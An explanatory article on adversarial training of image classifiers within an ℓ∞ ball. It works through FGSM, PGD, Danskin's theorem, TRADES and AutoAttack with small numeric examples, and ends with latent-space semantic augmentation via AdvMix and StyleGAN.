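# Adversarial training within an ℓ∞ ball, and its use as a baseline for semantic augmentation

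## Image classifiers and two ways to vary an image

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "dog" or "smiling" to a picture. A search looks for a small change to each training picture that makes the classifier do badly, and the classifier then learns from the changed picture. In the best-known version, no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount. Two photographs of the same thing mostly differ in other ways, such as the lighting, the colours or the make-up on a face. Semantic augmentation uses a generative model, a program that produces images, to make training pictures that differ in those ways. Work on semantic augmentation uses adversarial training on pixels as the baseline to outperform.

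### Pixels, scores and loss

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Mathematically, the grid is a long list. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is a list of 784 numbers.

A classifier turns such a list into one score per label. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a toy image of four pixels and three labels: cat, chicken and dog. For each label, the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. If the scores are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier answers "chicken". A deep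 neural network ends with the same steps, after many earlier layers of computation.

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called a loss. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the toy picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, about 2.30. People judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Training uses the loss instead because a tiny change to a weight changes the loss slightly but almost always leaves every label, and therefore the accuracy, the same.

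Gradient descent trains a classifier using the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many batches of images. The gradient can also be taken with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed. It then shows how to change the image to raise the loss, and most attacks on classifiers are based on this.

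### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training on unmodified images, or nominal training, minimises the average loss over the n training images:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label and L the loss. This average depends only on the classifier's behaviour at the n training points. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a large network can make the average tiny by memorising the training data. Memorising the data does not determine how the network behaves right next to those points.

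Suppose an image can appear in five versions, and there are only two labels. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on four versions and 2.1 on the fifth. Classifier B has a loss of 0.6 on all five. A has the lower average loss, 0.5 against 0.6, but B's worst-case loss is much lower, 0.6 against 2.1. A gets the fifth version wrong because it gives the correct label a probability of only 12%. B gives the correct label a probability of 55% on every version, so it gets all five right.

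Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based adversarial training on the second measure. They minimised the average, over images, of the highest loss within each image's set of allowed versions. The worst case is therefore taken over the versions of one image, and every image still counts equally, so the result depends heavily on what the set contains.

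### How large is a change to an image?

A perturbation δ is a list of changes added to an image's pixel values. Limiting its size requires a norm, a rule that turns the list into a single number.

An ordinary 8-bit image file holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software divides them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. The smallest change that such a file can record is therefore 1/255, about 0.004. Take an image of three pixels and two perturbations:

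- a = (8/255, −8/255, 8/255), which shifts every pixel by eight levels;
- b = (0, 14/255, 0), which shifts one pixel by fourteen levels.

The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares. It is √(64 + 64 + 64)/255, about 13.9/255, for a and 14/255 for b, so the two are nearly equal in this norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, which is 8/255 for a and 14/255 for b.

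The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image is the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, the ball contains the image after perturbation a but not after perturbation b. For three pixels the "ball" is a cube, since each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. Pixel values must also stay in the valid range, so attack software clips them, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

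Writing ε as 8/255 shows that it equals eight brightness levels, or about 3% of the range from black to white. Mądry and colleagues wrote the same quantity as ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observes that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because the file format discards them. That argument does not apply to changes of eight levels, or 8/255. The case for 8/255 has to be that the picture still looks the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

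### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that image classifiers can give nearly identical images different labels, which had not been expected of a good classifier. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make the network output that label, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, so they solved it approximately. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a perturbation that changed the label and was difficult to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of these, AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, labels every image an ostrich.

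They also compared perturbations designed to cause errors with random noise. For one small network trained on MNIST digits, designed perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. Every training image therefore has misclassified images close to it, but they are so rare that random sampling hardly ever finds one. Images made to fool one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

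A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only the weighted sum from the toy classifier. If pixel i changes by δᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε gives each change the same sign as the pixel's weight, so every product is positive. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are.

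Suppose ε = 8/255 and every weight has absolute value 0.1. With three pixels, the score moves by less than 0.01. With 784 pixels, it moves by about 2.5, which is more than the gap of 1.9 between "chicken" and "dog" in the textbook example. Random noise has much less effect because its signs are random, so most of the products cancel and the typical shift is about 0.09.

Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that a deep network, though not a weighted sum, behaves enough like one near any given image. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after such a change. Their best-known picture, which the review *Adversarial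 Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, shows a panda that the network labels a gibbon after an unnoticeable change.

### Augmentation by rule

Long before this, practitioners trained on altered copies of their images because they lacked data, a practice called data augmentation. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is mirrored or slightly cropped, so flips and crops supply new images whose labels nobody has to check, though these images closely resemble one another. The AlexNet paper, quoted in a Hacettepe University tutorial (2017), reported that crops and reflections multiplied the training set by 2,048, and that without them the network overfitted badly (it fitted the training images at the expense of new ones).

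Someone has to know which alterations are harmless. A flip that does nothing to a dog turns a "b" into a "d". Zhang and colleagues wanted a recipe without such knowledge, and their method, mixup, blends two random training images together with their labels:

mixed image = λ · image 1 + (1 − λ) · image 2
mixed label = λ · label 1 + (1 − λ) · label 2

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.7, a photograph of a cat mixed with one of a dog gives a double exposure with the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Training images evidently don't have to look realistic to be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' 2017 experiments, training on these mixtures reduced a standard network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a mid-sized network improved by 0.2 percentage points after a short training run and about 1.5 after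 a longer one.

Besides adding data, augmentation can change which classifier counts as best. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two inputs, −1 and 1. The positive label occurs a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. A logistic model, which passes a weighted input through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, can match both frequencies exactly, and nominal training finds that solution. Mixup also creates inputs in between, where its blended labels lie on a straight line while the model's probabilities follow the curve. At 0.5, the blended label averages 0.625 and the model gives 0.634. The perfect fit to the original data therefore no longer minimizes the loss, and training with mixup leads to a different model.

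### Variation through a latent code

A programmer can write down a flip, crop or blend in a line or two, but not the change in a photo of a face when the lamp moves to the other side, because the effect on each pixel depends on the shape of the nose, the direction of the light and much else.

Generative models avoid this problem by learning from examples. Many represent an image as a latent code, a fairly short list of numbers. The latent space is the space of all such codes, and the model's decoder turns a code into an image. Some models also have an encoder, which turns an image into a code.

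Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, built an early model of this type for faces. Its encoder turns an image of 150 by 150 pixels into 200 numbers, and its decoder turns those back into an image. They trained it on small batches of faces in which only one thing varied, such as the direction of the light. Within each of these batches, they replaced all but one of the 200 numbers with their batch averages, so the remaining number had to account for everything that changed. After training, one can encode a face, change only the lighting number, and decode the result to get the same face under a different light.

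A change like this, which is visible and meaningful but doesn't affect the correct label, is a semantic variation. Kulkarni and colleagues used computer-generated faces, so they could control the lighting and make batches of images in which only one thing varied. Ordinary photographs don't come in such batches, so a code learned from them may not separate lighting from identity cleanly.

Semantic variations can change pixel values by very large amounts. For example, doubling the light would take three pixels from (0.20, 0.40, 0.45) to (0.40, 0.80, 0.90), a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.45, or about 115/255. This is far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, though the ball does contain many patterns of faint speckle that no change in lighting could produce.

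### Which variations, and who picks them?

Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on that adversarial training differs from the usual kind of data augmentation, which adds changes expected in the test images. Adversarial training instead adds inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose faults in the classifier. To test whether searching for such inputs helped, they also trained a network on MNIST with random shifts of ±ε in each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign images, against 17.9% for a network trained on such images directly. The second figure makes adversarial training look better than it is, because the attack was the same one-step method that had supplied the training images. Still, both networks had trained on images from the same ℓ∞ ball, and most of the difference in error came from how those images were chosen.

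The search can also go beyond pixels. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, searched latent codes for the variation of a face that their classifier handled worst, and compared the results with random latent variation and with adversarial training at ε = 4/255 and 8/255. Their comparison involves two separate decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a classifier should learn from small arbitrary changes to an image's pixels or from plausible changes to what it depicts. The second is whether training should draw these variations at random or search for the worst.

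## How adversarial training within an ℓ∞ ball works

Mądry and colleagues wrote their worst-case objective as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for all the weights of the classifier.
- x is an image and y is its correct label.
- E is the average over the distribution that images and labels come from. In practice, training uses the average over the training images.
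- δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, here those that keep the image inside its ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.
- L is the loss, usually cross-entropy.

The inner maximisation in the formula holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on one image, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this highest loss low on average. Mądry and colleagues traced problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began publishing on them in 1939.

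If the inner maximum, the highest loss in the ball around an image, is below log 2 (about 0.69), then the correct label has a probability above 50% everywhere in the ball, and no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the ball, and a search that stops at a low one makes the classifier look safer than it is.

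### One step, derived and worked through

The simplest search treats the loss as if it were linear. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The change in loss is a weighted sum of the pixel changes, like the score of a linear classifier, so the best perturbation again makes every product positive: δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

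Suppose a linear classifier for three-pixel images has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no added constant. It outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) has the correct label +1, and its score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the classifier is right by a small margin. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is log(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.644.

Now let ε = 0.1. For an image labelled +1, a lower score means a higher loss, so the attack lowers pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, changing the image by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The image becomes (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the score becomes 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.15 = −0.25. The predicted label changes from +1 to −1, and the loss rises to log(1 + e^(0.25)) = 0.826. The score has fallen by 0.35, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights (2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5).

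The linear approximation gives a loss of 0.811, slightly too low because the logistic loss curves upwards. It still gives the right perturbation, because a lower score always means a higher loss here and no other point in the ball has a lower score. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their method is therefore exact for this type of classifier. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack at ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

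For a linear classifier there is even a formula for the worst-case loss:

log(1 + exp(ε · ‖w‖₁ − y · score))

Here ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights and y is +1 or −1. Training on this loss discourages large weights, much like adding ‖w‖₁ to the loss as a penalty. But as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the norm here is inside the logistic function, so the penalty fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin.

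### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes from one point of the ball to another, so the direction that looks worst from the original image may turn out to be a poor one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start at a random point in the ball, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
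3. Move every pixel by a step of size α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip to the ball: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value that is within ε.
5. Clip to the valid range, so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_now, y)) )

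where Π, the projection, returns an image to the nearest allowed one. Projecting onto a complicated set can be hard, but the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so clipping each pixel on its own is enough. The step uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as the one-step attack: if no pixel may move by more than α, this move raises the linear approximation the most.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a ball of radius eight brightness levels and seven steps of two levels each. The ball would let a pixel with an original value of 250 range from 242 to 258, but valid values stop at 255. If the random start puts the pixel at 247 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 249, 251, 253 and 255, and stays there. Seven steps can cover 14 levels, nearly the ball's full width of 16, so a pixel that starts on the wrong side can usually still reach the other.

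### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates between this search and an ordinary weight update:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image, with the current weights held fixed.
3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbed images as fixed inputs.
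5. Move the weights a small step against the gradient.
6. Discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

Each perturbed image exploits a particular version of the weights, so it is of little use once the weights change. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* compares the alternation to a zero-sum game in which two players take turns responding to each other's latest move. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an equal mixture of the losses on clean and perturbed images, whereas Mądry and colleagues used only the perturbed images. They also ran PGD from a single random start per image, since the next pass through the data would use a new start anyway. Each PGD step requires its own gradient, so the method takes several times as much computation as nominal training.

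One update of the linear classifier lowers the worst-case loss more when it uses the perturbed image than when it uses the original. With a step size of 0.5, training on the perturbed image (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) changes the weights from (2, −1, 0.5) to about (2.03, −0.83, 0.58). The worst-case loss falls from 0.826 to 0.755. The ℓ1 norm of the weights, which determines how much an attacker can change the score within the ℓ∞ ball, falls from 3.50 to 3.44. Training on the original image instead gives weights of about (2.05, −0.88, 0.60), which lowers the worst-case loss only to 0.769 and raises the ℓ1 norm to 3.52.

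### Why update the weights at the perturbed image?

Step 4 of the training loop looks like a shortcut because it computes the gradient at a fixed perturbation, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this about their own method. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't account for how the attack changes when the weights do.

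Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which ignoring the reaction does no harm. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the ball around an image. The theorem requires the set of perturbations to be compact (the ball, which is closed and bounded, qualifies). It also requires the loss to be differentiable in the weights for every perturbation, with a gradient that varies continuously. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

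∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image. For example, with the linear classifier, the lowest score in the ball for an image labelled +1 is w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Its derivative with respect to weight i is xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ), which is pixel i of the perturbed image. This is also the derivative of the ordinary score at that image, so both methods give the same update.

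Real networks violate the conditions in several ways. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, so the loss has kinks where it is not differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argued that these kinks make up a vanishingly small share of points and that training will never land on one in practice.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima. They addressed this by applying the theorem to a smaller region of the ball in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but this guarantee is weaker because the loss at a worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball could rise. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal solution is zero, so training stops making progress.

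Even if the search is perfect, φ has no single gradient when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of the theorem for losses that are convex in the weights, in which every weighted average of the gradients at the tied perturbations is a subgradient, or generalised gradient, of φ. But a step against a subgradient can increase a function's value. Mądry and colleagues had claimed in a corollary that the gradient at any one maximiser, unless it is zero, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample that holds however small the step is.

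This can happen, for example, when two perturbations, P and Q, tie for the highest loss. Suppose that changing two weights by small amounts a and b changes the loss under P by a + b and the loss under Q by −2a + b. If PGD returns P, the update lowers both weights by t. The loss under P drops by 2t, but the loss under Q rises by t, so the highest loss goes up. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses. The corollary's proof shows that the worst-case loss rises if the weights move along the gradient. The step from there to the claim that it must fall if they move the opposite way fails when there is a tie, because the loss can then rise in both directions.

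Exact ties are presumably rare in a real network, but near-ties look common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost the same loss. A near-tie can spoil a step that is not tiny. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method to deal with this. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as approximating the steepest downward direction from a finite collection of maximisers, so that no single one decides the update. In tests on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster than with ordinary PGD training, but Latorre and colleagues limited that claim to the early stages of training and to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's intermediate values). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which they said current theory could not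 explain.

Danskin's theorem therefore motivates the training loop but doesn't prove that it works on deep networks, so the case for the method rests on experiments. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly states that the theorem does not strictly apply, because nobody solves the inner problem exactly, but that the trained networks are still quite robust, at least to the kind of perturbation used in training.

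### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues first tested whether PGD reliably finds a high loss. For five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the ball and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both nominally and adversarially trained networks. The runs reached distinct maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them.

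From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks will not find much higher losses than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all of them. They added that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist. Even 100,000 starts cover very little of a cube with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and five images are a small sample. The experiment supports the claim that such maxima, if they exist, are hard to find by following gradients.

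They also varied the size of the network. Even when a straight line can separate a set of points, separating the cubes around them may need a much more complicated boundary, so robust classification should require a larger network. On MNIST they started with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, then repeatedly doubled the network's size. Small networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks classified accurately when trained on unperturbed images. As the networks grew, the loss on perturbed images fell.

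On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a standard network ten times as wide raised its clean accuracy under PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The extra width seems mainly to have reduced the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training.

The wide network also shows why a one-step search is not enough for training. All the attacks in this table use a ball of eight brightness levels, or ε = 8/255:

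| Training method | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained with the one-step attack classified images perturbed by that attack more accurately than clean ones, but it misclassified every image under PGD. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute a narrow range of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training is more reasonable at small ε, where the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to land near the points that PGD finds.

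The bottom row shows the result that made the method a standard reference. In 2017, an adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 3.5% for the same network with standard training. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, about eight points lower than with standard training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later methods have improved on it.

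The results on MNIST looked much better. The network adversarially trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3 had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Under the strongest attack tested, with 100 steps and 20 random starts per image, its accuracy was still 89.3%. The accuracy of a normally trained network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under just the one-step attack.

The trained weights suggest how the network managed this. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of those had a single non-zero weight, so it only scaled the image and set values below a threshold to zero. After a change of at most 0.3, a black pixel is still no higher than 0.3 and a white one no lower than 0.7, so a threshold in between restores the original picture. Thresholds cannot be the full explanation, because when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training,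 PGD still fooled it on every test image. But thresholds do make MNIST unusually easy, since photographs are full of intermediate values for which no such threshold exists. No training can protect a network once ε reaches 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

The loss of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, apart from ε itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied one with a method called TRADES. (The first author is not the Zhang of mixup.) They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that some perturbation in the ball can make the classifier get wrong:

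robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes.

The two parts can conflict. In the paper's toy example, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. The conflict arises here because the ball is so large that the correct label changes inside it. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show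 how much of the conflict on photographs has the same cause.

The TRADES loss has one term for each type of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for the clean image, and f(x′) is the list for a perturbed one. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is large if some perturbation can move the probabilities far from those for the clean image, whether or not the clean image's probabilities are right. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal.

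Suppose that, with two labels, the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.4 on the worst perturbed image. The loss of Mądry and colleagues is −log 0.4 = 0.92, which does not depend on the 0.7. In TRADES, the first term, for accuracy on the clean image, is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) = 0.18. With 1/λ = 1, the total is 0.54, most of it from the accuracy term. With 1/λ = 6, the total is 1.46, three quarters of it from the divergence.

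TRADES also uses PGD to search for x′, but adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step. Without the noise, the attack would never move, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so its gradient there is also zero. The second term doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can also be computed for unlabelled images.

The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. In tests with a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, raising the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

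With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), against 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Their model's clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% against 87.3%. A model trained with 1/λ = 1 beat the older one on both measures by one or two points, so part of the gain came from the different loss rather than from trading clean accuracy for robustness. The accuracies under attack still depended on PGD finding the worst perturbations.

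### AutoAttack: why PGD stopped being the standard test

An attack can show that a classifier fails on an image, but it can't prove that the classifier is robust on that image. If PGD finds no adversarial example, there may be none in the ball, or PGD may have failed to find one. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high.

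Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD as a test, one of which is its fixed step size. The best step size varies between models, and with most step sizes the loss levels off after a few steps, so running more steps can make the test seem more thorough than it is.

The other is cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish. Take the textbook classifier from earlier, with scores of 1.0 for "cat", 2.2 for "chicken" and 0.3 for "dog". Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answers, because the largest score stays the largest. But the probability of "cat" becomes about e^(−120), which is too small for the usual 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds it to zero and the probability of "chicken" to one, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and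 PGD has no direction in which to move. The classifier then looks robust under PGD, although it is as easy to fool as before.

This happened with a published model. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, and Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD still left it at 79.7% when it used cross-entropy. With a different loss, the same search brought it down to 41.2%. The loss they designed for this purpose, the difference of logits ratio, works directly with the scores z:

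−(z_correct − z_best other) / (z_largest − z_third largest)

For the chicken it is −(2.2 − 1.0)/(2.2 − 0.3), or −0.63. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change this value, because the factor cancels. The value is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

Auto-PGD also adjusts the step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

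AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the ratio loss, which aims in turn at each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks are deliberately varied because Croce and Hein found that each did badly on some models where another succeeded. Nobody tunes the settings for a particular model, so results from different papers are also comparable.

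They retested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Several methods that had claimed to beat adversarial training were clearly worse than the model of Mądry and colleagues.

Adversarial training itself lost only a modest amount of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0% and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. On MNIST, the model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 89.6% to 88.5%. These results largely support their choice of PGD as a search to train with, but their conjecture covered only attacks that use gradients. On the MNIST model, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left an accuracy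 of 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left 90.6%, so Square Attack found mistakes that the gradient-based searches had missed.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. One MNIST classifier they tested had a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, which is therefore within one point of the true value. Most models have no such proof, so AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on their robust accuracy. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench had used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences.

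## How training on latent-space variations works

The worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues does not depend on the ℓ∞ ball. It works with any set of variations that a program can search. Gowal and colleagues kept the objective and replaced the ball with a set T of transformations, such as changes in lighting or make-up:

min over θ of E [ max over t in T of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

AdvMix minimises what its paper calls the semantic adversarial risk. Semantic transformations have no simple formula, so the method defines the transformations T through the decoder of a generative model.

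### Splitting the code in two

Suppose an ideal decoder makes every image from a code with two parts. The first part, z∥, may carry information about the label. The second, z⊥, is irrelevant to it. For a coloured digit, z∥ would hold the shape and z⊥ the colour. A transformation keeps the first part and replaces the second:

t(x) = dec(z∥, new z⊥)

The replacement can come from another image. If image A supplies z∥ and image B supplies z⊥, the result keeps A's label. Mixup blends whole images, so it has to blend their labels too.

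Gowal and colleagues illustrated the difference between AdvMix and mixup with 200 points in a plane. A point's height is near 0 for one label and near 20 for the other, while its horizontal position is near 0 or 10 for either label. AdvMix exchanges horizontal positions, which puts new points where there are already data. Mixup also puts points at heights between 0 and 20, where there are almost none. Gowal and colleagues pointed out that the comparison favors AdvMix, because it is given the coordinate that determines the label and mixup is not. The example also shows why AdvMix swaps codes instead of averaging them, because the average of 0 and 10 is 5, a horizontal position that few points have.

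The assumption that keeps the label correct is one of conditional independence:

P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥)

Once z∥ is known, z⊥ provides no further information about the label, though z⊥ and the label may still be correlated. For example, if every 3 in a training set is red and every 7 is green, colour (z⊥) and shape (z∥) each predict the label perfectly, so colour adds nothing once the shape is known. Nominal training can produce a classifier that relies on either. AdvMix turns a red 3 green and keeps the label "3", so a classifier that relies on colour has a high loss.

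The assumption fails when z⊥ contains something the label depends on. Changing the colours of a face should be harmless for a smile detector but would produce wrong labels for a lipstick detector. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that a suitable split is rarely available, because people do not always know which variations should affect the label.

### Coarse and fine styles in StyleGAN

In practice, the decoder came from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN's mapping network turns a list of random numbers (512 for the face model) into a style code, and its decoder builds the image from this code.

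Different parts of the style code control the image at different resolutions. The coarse styles affect high-level features such as pose, and the fine styles mainly affect the colour scheme. Combining the coarse styles of one face with the fine styles of another produces the first face with the second face's colours.

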